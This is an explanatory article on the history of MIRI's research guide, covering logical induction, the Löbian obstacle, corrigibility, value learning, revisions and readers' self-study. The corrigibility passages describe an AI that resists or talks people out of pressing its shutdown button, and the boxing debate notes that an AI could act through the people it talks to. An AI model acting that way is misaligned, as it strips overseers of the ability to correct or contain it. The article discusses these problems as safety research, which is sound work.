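Soares explains logical uncertainty with a box that has one chute going in and two coming out. A complicated machine inside carries a ball from the top to one of the two exits. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box is uncertain about the world. Someone who knows exactly which machine it is and how it works, but doesn't have time to figure out where the ball will go, is logically uncertain.

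Jaynes's robot can't be in that position, because standard probability theory makes every statement at least as probable as anything that implies it, even if no one has worked out the implication. An AI would face logical uncertainty whenever it reasoned about a complicated program, such as another agent.

Soares knew of no good textbook on the subject in 2014. The guide suggests adding chapters 1, 5, 6 and 9 of William Feller's *An Introduction to Probability Theory and Its Applications* to the four chapters of Jaynes. They cover sample spaces, conditional probability, the binomial and Poisson distributions, and random variables. This is ordinary probability, which a reader needs in order to see what the papers change:

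- **Haim Gaifman (1964)** spread probability over models, where each model makes every sentence either true or false. This reasoner doesn't know which model is right but would know everything that followed from it, like the person who doesn't know which machine is in the box.
- **Marcus Hutter and colleagues (2013)** found a distribution over sentences with very attractive properties, assuming infinite computing power and imaginary devices that solve the halting problem. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no program can even approximate it.
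- **Demski (2012)** described a distribution that a program can approximate. It picks sentences at random, favouring short ones, and throws out any that contradict those already chosen. A sentence's probability is the chance that the resulting theory implies it.
- **Paul Christiano (2014)** considered more practical reasoners, whose probabilities have to respect an implication only once they have proved it. This leaves open what the probabilities should be before then.

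The guide still says that no formal theory of logical uncertainty exists. That claim has needed at least a qualification since September 2016, when Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, including Soares, published what they called a partial solution in *Logical Induction*. Soares never added the paper to the guide.

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it's false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A slow process proves theorems one after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

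Suppose the market kept pricing "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 5 cents for later and later digits. About one share in ten would pay out $1, so a trader who bought them all would make an average of 5 cents a share, and the total profit would grow without limit. The price therefore has to settle at about 10 cents, long before anyone calculates those digits (unless there is some quick way to predict them). Likewise, if two sentences clearly can't both be true but their prices add up to more than $1, a trader can profit by selling both.

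Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets this criterion. Each day it finds prices at which a combination of traders wouldn't want to trade, and it considers more traders over time. They designed it to have two of 17 properties that people had wanted from such a reasoner: a program can run it, and efficient traders can't exploit it. Ten of the others followed, including a form of trust in its own future beliefs. That is good evidence for the criterion, though some of the ten hold only in the limit.

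The algorithm is far too slow to use, and it can't decide which questions are worth thinking about. It also doesn't always become certain of a general law as it sees more true instances, although no computable reasoner can do that and also be consistent in the limit. It's unclear how well it answers questions about impossible situations, such as the toy agent outputting Three, so it didn't solve MIRI's problem in decision theory. It is still the main result in the field, and *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel".

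### Vingean reflection

Vingean reflection is named after Vernor Vinge, who pointed out in 1993 that one can't in general predict exactly what a more intelligent agent will do. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) doubted that real agents would act on formal proofs alone, but considered proofs the best available model of how an AI could reason about a smarter successor. For example, a programmer can prove that a chess program only makes legal moves without knowing which moves it will make.

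Suppose an AI acts only when it has proved in a system T that the action is safe, and it tries to build a successor that follows the same rule.

1. The AI reads the successor's code and proves that if the successor takes an action, then T proves that the action is safe.
2. What it needs to prove is that if the successor takes an action, the action is safe.
3. To get there, it needs "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action the successor might take.
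4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T already proves safe. The AI would have to find a separate safety proof for each possible action, which means doing the successor's thinking in advance.

MIRI's researchers called this the Löbian obstacle. *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* proposes that the AI believe, outside its formal system, that the system is sound. A reader replied that the system plus this belief is a new system, which trusts the old one but not itself. The reply is good, because a system can get this kind of trust only from something stronger than itself. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built the rule "if P is provable, then P" into a theorem prover, but they had to assume a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the prover's usual axioms can't prove it exists.

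An AI can also give its successor a weaker system. PA+10 proves that PA+9 is consistent, PA+9 proves that PA+8 is consistent, and so on, but the sequence ends with the tenth successor, which uses PA. Starting from an infinite ordinal still allows only finitely many successors, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a technical way around this. In their construction, each system trusts the next one as long as a certain number doesn't encode a contradiction in standard set theory. Each system can check this for any particular number but can't prove it for all numbers at once. This blocks Löb's argument, so the successors no longer get weaker. Unfortunately, the first system also proves that set theory is contradictory, which is an odd belief for a reliable AI.

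Too much self-trust causes the opposite problem, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. An agent must press a button eventually, and each day it can either press the button or wait. It may wait only if it proves that someone will press the button later.

1. The agent knows that tomorrow's version will either press the button or prove that a later version will.
2. If it trusts tomorrow's proofs, the button gets pressed in both cases, so it may wait today.
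3. Tomorrow's version reasons in the same way, as does every later one, and nobody ever presses the button.

Christiano and colleagues designed a probabilistic logic that can reason about itself without the usual paradoxes, but Fallenstein showed that it has this problem.

Model theory explains how a system can be this wrong without contradicting itself. The agent's system proves that the button gets pressed on some day, and can also confirm for each particular day that the button isn't pressed. Such a system can have a model only if the model includes extra "numbers" that come after all the ordinary ones, and the button gets pressed on one of those. The supposed contradiction in set theory is an extra number of the same kind. A researcher who checks only for consistency will miss both faults.

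The guide relies on Herbert Enderton's *A Mathematical Introduction to Logic* for this, as the gentler replacement for Chang and Keisler. Enderton covers first-order logic, models and undecidability, which is roughly what the papers require. The book also helps with logical uncertainty, because Garrabrant and colleagues follow its way of breaking sentences into parts.

Research on this problem has since moved away from Löb's theorem. Demski writes in *Seeking collaborators* that he has lost interest in that approach and expects probabilistic guarantees to be strong enough. A limited result of this kind exists, based on logical induction. Demski knows of nobody else from the earlier group who still works on the problem. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Nada Amin takes a related idea from programming languages and proposes that self-modifying systems accept only changes that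 come with proofs.

### Problems with papers but no textbook

For realistic world-models, corrigibility and value learning, the guide relies on papers and blog posts. It comes closest to recommending a textbook for world-models, where Soares mentions Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* but thinks a paper by Shane Legg and Hutter is probably enough. The book is about an ideal agent that learns and acts from outside its environment, whereas MIRI's question was how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. A related question is how to keep the agent's goals referring to the right things as its understanding of the world changes. An agent that values diamonds and looks for carbon atoms may no longer recognise any carbon after it learns that atoms consist of smaller particles.

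Corrigibility means that an AI cooperates when its creators try to correct it. The field was so new that a paper or two would bring a reader up to date. The main puzzle was how to build an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, but has no incentive to cause or prevent the button press.

Value learning is the problem of getting an AI to learn what people want. For example, an AI trained on scenes of happy and sad people might conclude that people value smiling human shapes, and build large numbers of tiny smiling dolls. The longest item on the guide's reading list for value learning is William MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty*, which is about how to act when unsure which values are right. Soares tells readers they can skim it.

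## Revisions from 2014 to 2022 and how readers used the guide

When MIRI announced the guide in November 2014, it promised regular updates as new lines of research opened up. Soares posted a copy on LessWrong and warned that he would update only the version on MIRI's website. The copy is still online, so later changes are easy to see.

### Matching the guide to the technical agenda

MIRI hadn't finished its technical agenda when the guide came out. It had released only one of the supporting papers, on corrigibility, and Soares expected the rest within about two months. Until then he asked readers to take the importance of the problems largely on trust.

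MIRI (2015) announced "significant updates" to the guide in its 1 March newsletter, and Soares probably put the six problems in their present order then. By then he had written an overview paper for each of the other five problems, three of them with Fallenstein.

| Problem, in the present order | Place in November 2014 | Overview paper |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | 6th, as "naturalized induction" | *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* |
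| Decision theory | 4th | *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* |
| Logical uncertainty | 3rd | *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty* |
| Vingean reflection | 2nd, as "tiling agents" | *Vingean Reflection* |
| Corrigibility | 1st | *Corrigibility* (already in the 2014 text) |
| Value learning | 5th | *The Value Learning Problem* |

The new order follows three challenges that Soares describes in the revised introduction. The first four problems are about making an AI reliable, corrigibility is about making sure that designers can correct their own mistakes in it, and value learning is about getting it to learn good goals.

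Soares moved the puzzle of the agent that values diamonds from value learning to world-models. His reason was that a good model of the world must both make predictions and let people state their goals in terms of it.

The overview papers made some of the older reading unnecessary. In 2014 Soares complained that nobody had properly written up the flaws of updateless decision theory, and sent readers to forum posts instead. The revised guide still links to the posts that introduced the theory, but only for their "historical interest", because the overview paper covers nearly everything in them. Soares also stopped using the term "Friendly AI".

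MIRI published an annotated bibliography for the technical agenda at the same time. It covers the research literature on the agenda's problems, so it suits people who can already read the papers. The guide starts at a more basic level, with textbooks, and includes advice on studying and joining the team.

### The missing AI textbook

One of the first readers noticed that the 2014 list had no book on artificial intelligence. Soares replied that knowing what current AI could do was useful but not necessary for understanding MIRI's open problems. Another reader, who was trying to build a general AI after work, found this reply "extremely hard to take" seriously.

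This critic pointed out that every real AI program simplifies the theory behind it to run on real hardware. If a proof of safety depends on something programmers have to simplify away, the proof is useless, so theorists need to know which simplifications are unavoidable. The critic also borrowed an example from the opening chapters of Russell and Norvig. Suppose a program is looking for a route of k steps and has b choices at each step. Searching forward from the start checks about bᵏ possibilities. Searching from both ends and meeting in the middle checks only about 2bᵏᐟ², which for ten choices and six steps is 2,000 instead of a million. The critic wanted MIRI to work the same way, forward from theory and backward from programs people could build.

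Soares answered that MIRI couldn't search backward because it didn't yet have a goal to start from. Nobody could say exactly what it would mean for an AI to be friendly, and MIRI's researchers were "still looking for the target". He returned to his example of Shannon's procedure for perfect chess. Shannon had to know a lot of computer science to find it, but not the game-playing tricks of 1950. Later programmers did need such tricks, and Soares expected AI safety to reach that stage eventually.

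Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, had some sympathy with both sides. He pointed out that Shannon at least knew the rules of chess, and would probably have found nothing useful if he had looked for a method of winning any game at all, including football, tag and twenty questions. Sotala also gave an example closer to MIRI's work. Suppose MIRI spent years defining friendliness in terms of expected utility, while people building AI systems discovered that this was the wrong way to think about decisions and found a better one. MIRI's work would then be wasted even as a theory of ideal computers. This is a good argument, especially since Soares gave a 15% chance that the utility framework would prove inadequate.

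Soares agreed that theorists had to understand computation. But he thought the contents of an AI textbook were more like the programming languages of the 1950s, which Shannon could do without, than like the rules of chess. He also said that MIRI, with only three full-time researchers, couldn't try everything. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook, was already looking at approaches that made more use of existing AI.

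Much of the disagreement was about when dangerous AI would arrive. The critic thought it might be only 5 to 20 years away, and wanted MIRI to work on "boxing", which means keeping an AI from acting on the outside world. Soares gave a 95% probability to a range of 5 to 150 years, with a mean of about 50, though he agreed that MIRI should plan for 20 or 30. He also doubted that boxing was as simple as it sounded, because an AI that talks to people can act through them. If the critic's dates were right, a programme that started with decades of theory would probably be too slow. Sotala's argument doesn't depend on the date, however, and reading one introductory textbook is a precaution that takes little time.

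Soares conceded on the book itself. He first listed Russell and Norvig's textbook near the bottom of the guide, and it is now among the basics.

### A few new books

The guide changed little after mid-2015. In March 2019 a reader who was looking for papers on corrigibility asked on LessWrong whether MIRI had stopped updating its list. In the resulting thread, *Question: MIRI Corrigbility Agenda* (2019), a member of MIRI's staff gave all the major changes since mid-2015:

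- Pearl's book on probabilistic reasoning replaced *Probabilistic Graphical Models* by Daphne Koller and Nir Friedman.
- *Mathematics for Computer Science*, by Lehman and co-authors, replaced Rosen's discrete mathematics.
- Wasserman's statistics textbook and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's machine learning textbook were new, as was a paper by Jessica Taylor and colleagues that set out MIRI's machine learning agenda.
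- Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* came in, and *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an anthology on dangers to humanity in general, went out.

MIRI seems to have made the second change at the suggestion of a reader, Richard Reitz. He had argued for it in his 2017 *Book Review*, after reading the new book and parts of Rosen and two other competing textbooks.

The staff member admitted that the guide was "missing a lot of new material". It was missing fewer papers on corrigibility than one might expect. A researcher who surveyed the subject in mid-2019 later wrote in the thread that they were surprised by how little new work had appeared in formal papers since 2015. The survey began with about 60 papers, and only a few contained new work towards a solution. But there were also more forum posts than the researcher could read, and they felt that work on the problem had picked up a bit since the survey.

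The word "corrigible" had also become less clear. By MIRI's definition, a corrigible agent must not try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button. Many later authors required only that the agent shut down once somebody pressed the button, even if it had first tried to talk them out of pressing it. Somebody who had read only the papers in the guide wouldn't know this weaker meaning.

### The notes of 2016, 2019 and 2022

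MIRI didn't rewrite the guide to keep up with its research. Instead it added notes that sent readers elsewhere.

The September 2016 note is the shortest. MIRI had decided to split its time between agent foundations and the new machine learning agenda, which Taylor led. The note says that the guide covers only agent foundations, and it links to Taylor's paper for the machine learning agenda.

The staff member who answered the question about corrigibility in March 2019 also added a note at the top of the guide, advising people with a background in computing to apply for a workshop on AI risk or an engineering job at MIRI, and telling them they didn't need to know MIRI's research beforehand. This was a big change, because Soares had written the guide for people who wanted to join the team, and many of them could now skip it.

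Readers who wanted to understand the research were advised to start with *Embedded Agency*, a newer introduction to agent foundations, and with the *Alignment Research Field Guide*. They could then return to the textbooks for topics they wanted to study further. MIRI's Rob Bensinger described the field guide as advice based on experience of what makes research groups succeed. MIRI wrote it partly for MIRIx groups, outside groups whose basic expenses MIRI helped pay.

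For people who want problems to solve, the 2019 note recommends a set of exercises on fixed points by Scott Garrabrant, the MIRI researcher behind "Logical Induction". Garrabrant gave two answers to people who asked what math to study. The first was that he had found the introductory class in every branch of mathematics helpful and the later classes much less so. The second was to "learn enough math to understand all fixed point theorems". He considered this almost the same advice because these theorems appear throughout mathematics.

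A fixed point of a function f is an x for which f(x) = x. Suppose a radio station forecasts the chance p of a traffic jam, and some drivers stay home when they hear it, so the real chance is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. A forecast of 20% would be wrong, because the real chance would be 80%. But a forecast of 60% makes the real chance 60%, so it is correct even though it affects what it predicts.

Such a forecast exists for any f without sudden jumps. Since f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, the graph of f must meet the line y = p somewhere from p = 0 to p = 1, and at that point f(p) = p. If f jumps, there may be no correct forecast. For example, if everybody stays at home when the forecast is 50% or more, and otherwise everybody drives and causes a jam, the station is wrong whatever it announces. The proof that no machine can solve the halting problem works in much the same way, using a machine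 that does the opposite of whatever the forecaster predicts.

Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends the first result to any number of forecasts at once. Garrabrant and his colleagues used it to show that their market always has suitable prices. The self-referring sentences in the proofs of Gödel's and Löb's theorems are also fixed points, but of an operation on sentences instead of numbers. Garrabrant's advice is therefore a good way to choose what to study, because fixed points cover much of the logic in the guide and are a reason why topology, which Soares called optional, might matter to somebody studying agents that are part of the world they predict.

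MIRI added its last note in June 2022, saying that it was hiring less and had stopped running the workshops, at least for the time being. It again recommended the field guide, along with a post on how to get into independent research and a page of MIRI's conversations from late 2021. It referred further questions to LessWrong or to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. MIRI changed its focus around 2023, according to *Talk:Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (Vipul, 2024). A March 2026 newsletter in Longterm Wiki's copy of MIRI's blog opens by promoting a documentary about AI.

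### Readers who worked through the books

Two of the guide's first users met in its comments and made plans to study together. Both were about a quarter of the way through Rosen's discrete mathematics textbook, so they had started with an optional book rather than the ones Soares thought most important. One of them said set theory was next.

Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, left the fullest record. He decided in early 2018 that somebody had to make AI safe and that he wanted to help, although he remembered little formal mathematics. His series *Becoming Stronger*, which he called his journey through the guide, reviews 15 books. Only six of them are in the guide: Halmos, Russell and Norvig, Axler, Wasserman, Munkres, and *Computability and Logic*. The others include two volumes of real analysis (the theory behind calculus), Euclid's *Elements* and a manga guide to physiology. He also read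 Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David and five chapters of Jaynes.

Turner finished Halmos in just over a week during a busy term, far faster than the software developer who twice put the book down. *Computability and Logic* took him longer. One definition in the chapter on recursive functions confused him for days. He understood it only when he came back to the book months later, and he was upset to find that he could no longer follow the later chapters. He then reread a couple of earlier ones and was bored by how easy they were. He did every exercise in the first 19 chapters and skipped the rest.

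Turner was less positive later, writing in *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching* that he had become better at proofs but was "not really durably remembering 95% of the content". Four months after reading a third of a graph theory textbook, he barely remembered what had been new to him, though he had done dozens of exercises and thought hard about the definitions. The exception was real analysis, which isn't in the guide but which he used regularly in his research.

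Turner later completed a PhD on AI alignment, but it's hard to tell how much the reading helped. He thought the books had taught him a general skill, though he was gaining little from them by the time he stopped.

Turner also encouraged other people. One reader set aside 80 days to become useful to the field and planned three hours of reading a day around a full-time job. Turner persuaded this reader to learn the prerequisites before trying to program neural networks. The reader finished the four recommended chapters of Jaynes but gave up on Axler's linear algebra textbook after four chapters, and blamed this on skipping the exercises. By then several people were studying the guide's subjects together on a chat server.

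David Udell was still using the books in 2022, when he reviewed Halmos, Axler and Jaynes in *Math Upskilling Notes*. He named Turner and Soares among his inspirations and combined what he called "the old MIRI research guide" with two other lists. *a few thoughts on my self study for alignment research* describes choosing whichever subjects sounded interesting from the guide and from a newer list by John Wentworth.

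These records come from people who kept going long enough to write about it, and those who gave up early mostly didn't post reviews. The records do show that these readers followed Soares's advice to skip and replace books, and that none of them read the whole list.

A LessWrong reader asked whether the guide was enough for MIRI's newer research, including Garrabrant's own. Garrabrant replied that nobody had really updated it since before he joined in 2015, and that he had read almost none of the books. He still endorsed what he took to be the reasoning behind it, which was that somebody who wants to understand how minds work from the ground up should start with mathematics, and that in a field without settled methods it's better to learn the foundations of many subjects than to specialise in one.

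That seriously qualifies the list, since Garrabrant was the lead author of MIRI's main result on logical uncertainty. But he was already a mathematician, and Soares had always told mathematicians to skip the textbooks. Garrabrant's practical advice was probably more useful to the person asking. Anyone planning to study mathematics for two years and then apply to MIRI was better off first discussing the plan with someone who worked there.

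### Other researchers' lists

Vanessa Kosoy, who worked on one of the newer research directions, answered the same question with her own list. It covers computational complexity, advanced probability and "bandit" problems, in which a learner must find the best of several options by trying them. The only book it shares with the guide is Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's, which MIRI had added for its machine learning agenda. Kosoy recommended no logic textbook. A newcomer who wanted to work on her problems would have spent months on the wrong books by following the 2014 guide.

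Wentworth begins his *Study Guide* (2021) by explaining why researchers recommend such different routes into the field. They usually recommend something like the route they took themselves, and he says his own list is no exception. It is for students who want to do theoretical work like his, which uses mathematics and models from many subjects to understand agents in the real world. Soares had chosen books that a reader needed for particular papers, so his list went out of date along with the papers. Wentworth wanted to prepare students for problems that nobody understands yet, which is a reason to cover more subjects.

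A commenter on the 2014 guide had made a similar complaint about MIRI. One reader, asked whether a moral philosophy text belonged on the list, had said that MIRI's work needed mathematics. The commenter replied that a company full of C# programmers will always tell people to learn C#. Another reader answered that MIRI had hired mathematicians because it needed them. Both claims can be true, and Soares's own studies certainly influenced which books he chose.

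Wentworth's broader list, the *Study Guide*, had gaps too. One reader called stochastic processes, the mathematics of chance over time, its biggest omission. Another researcher objected that long lists in general keep students from real problems for too long. This researcher recommended learning linear algebra, basic probability and algorithms first, then starting to pose and solve small problems, and studying anything else as needed. Turner's experience with real analysis supports this advice, because he remembered the mathematics he was using.
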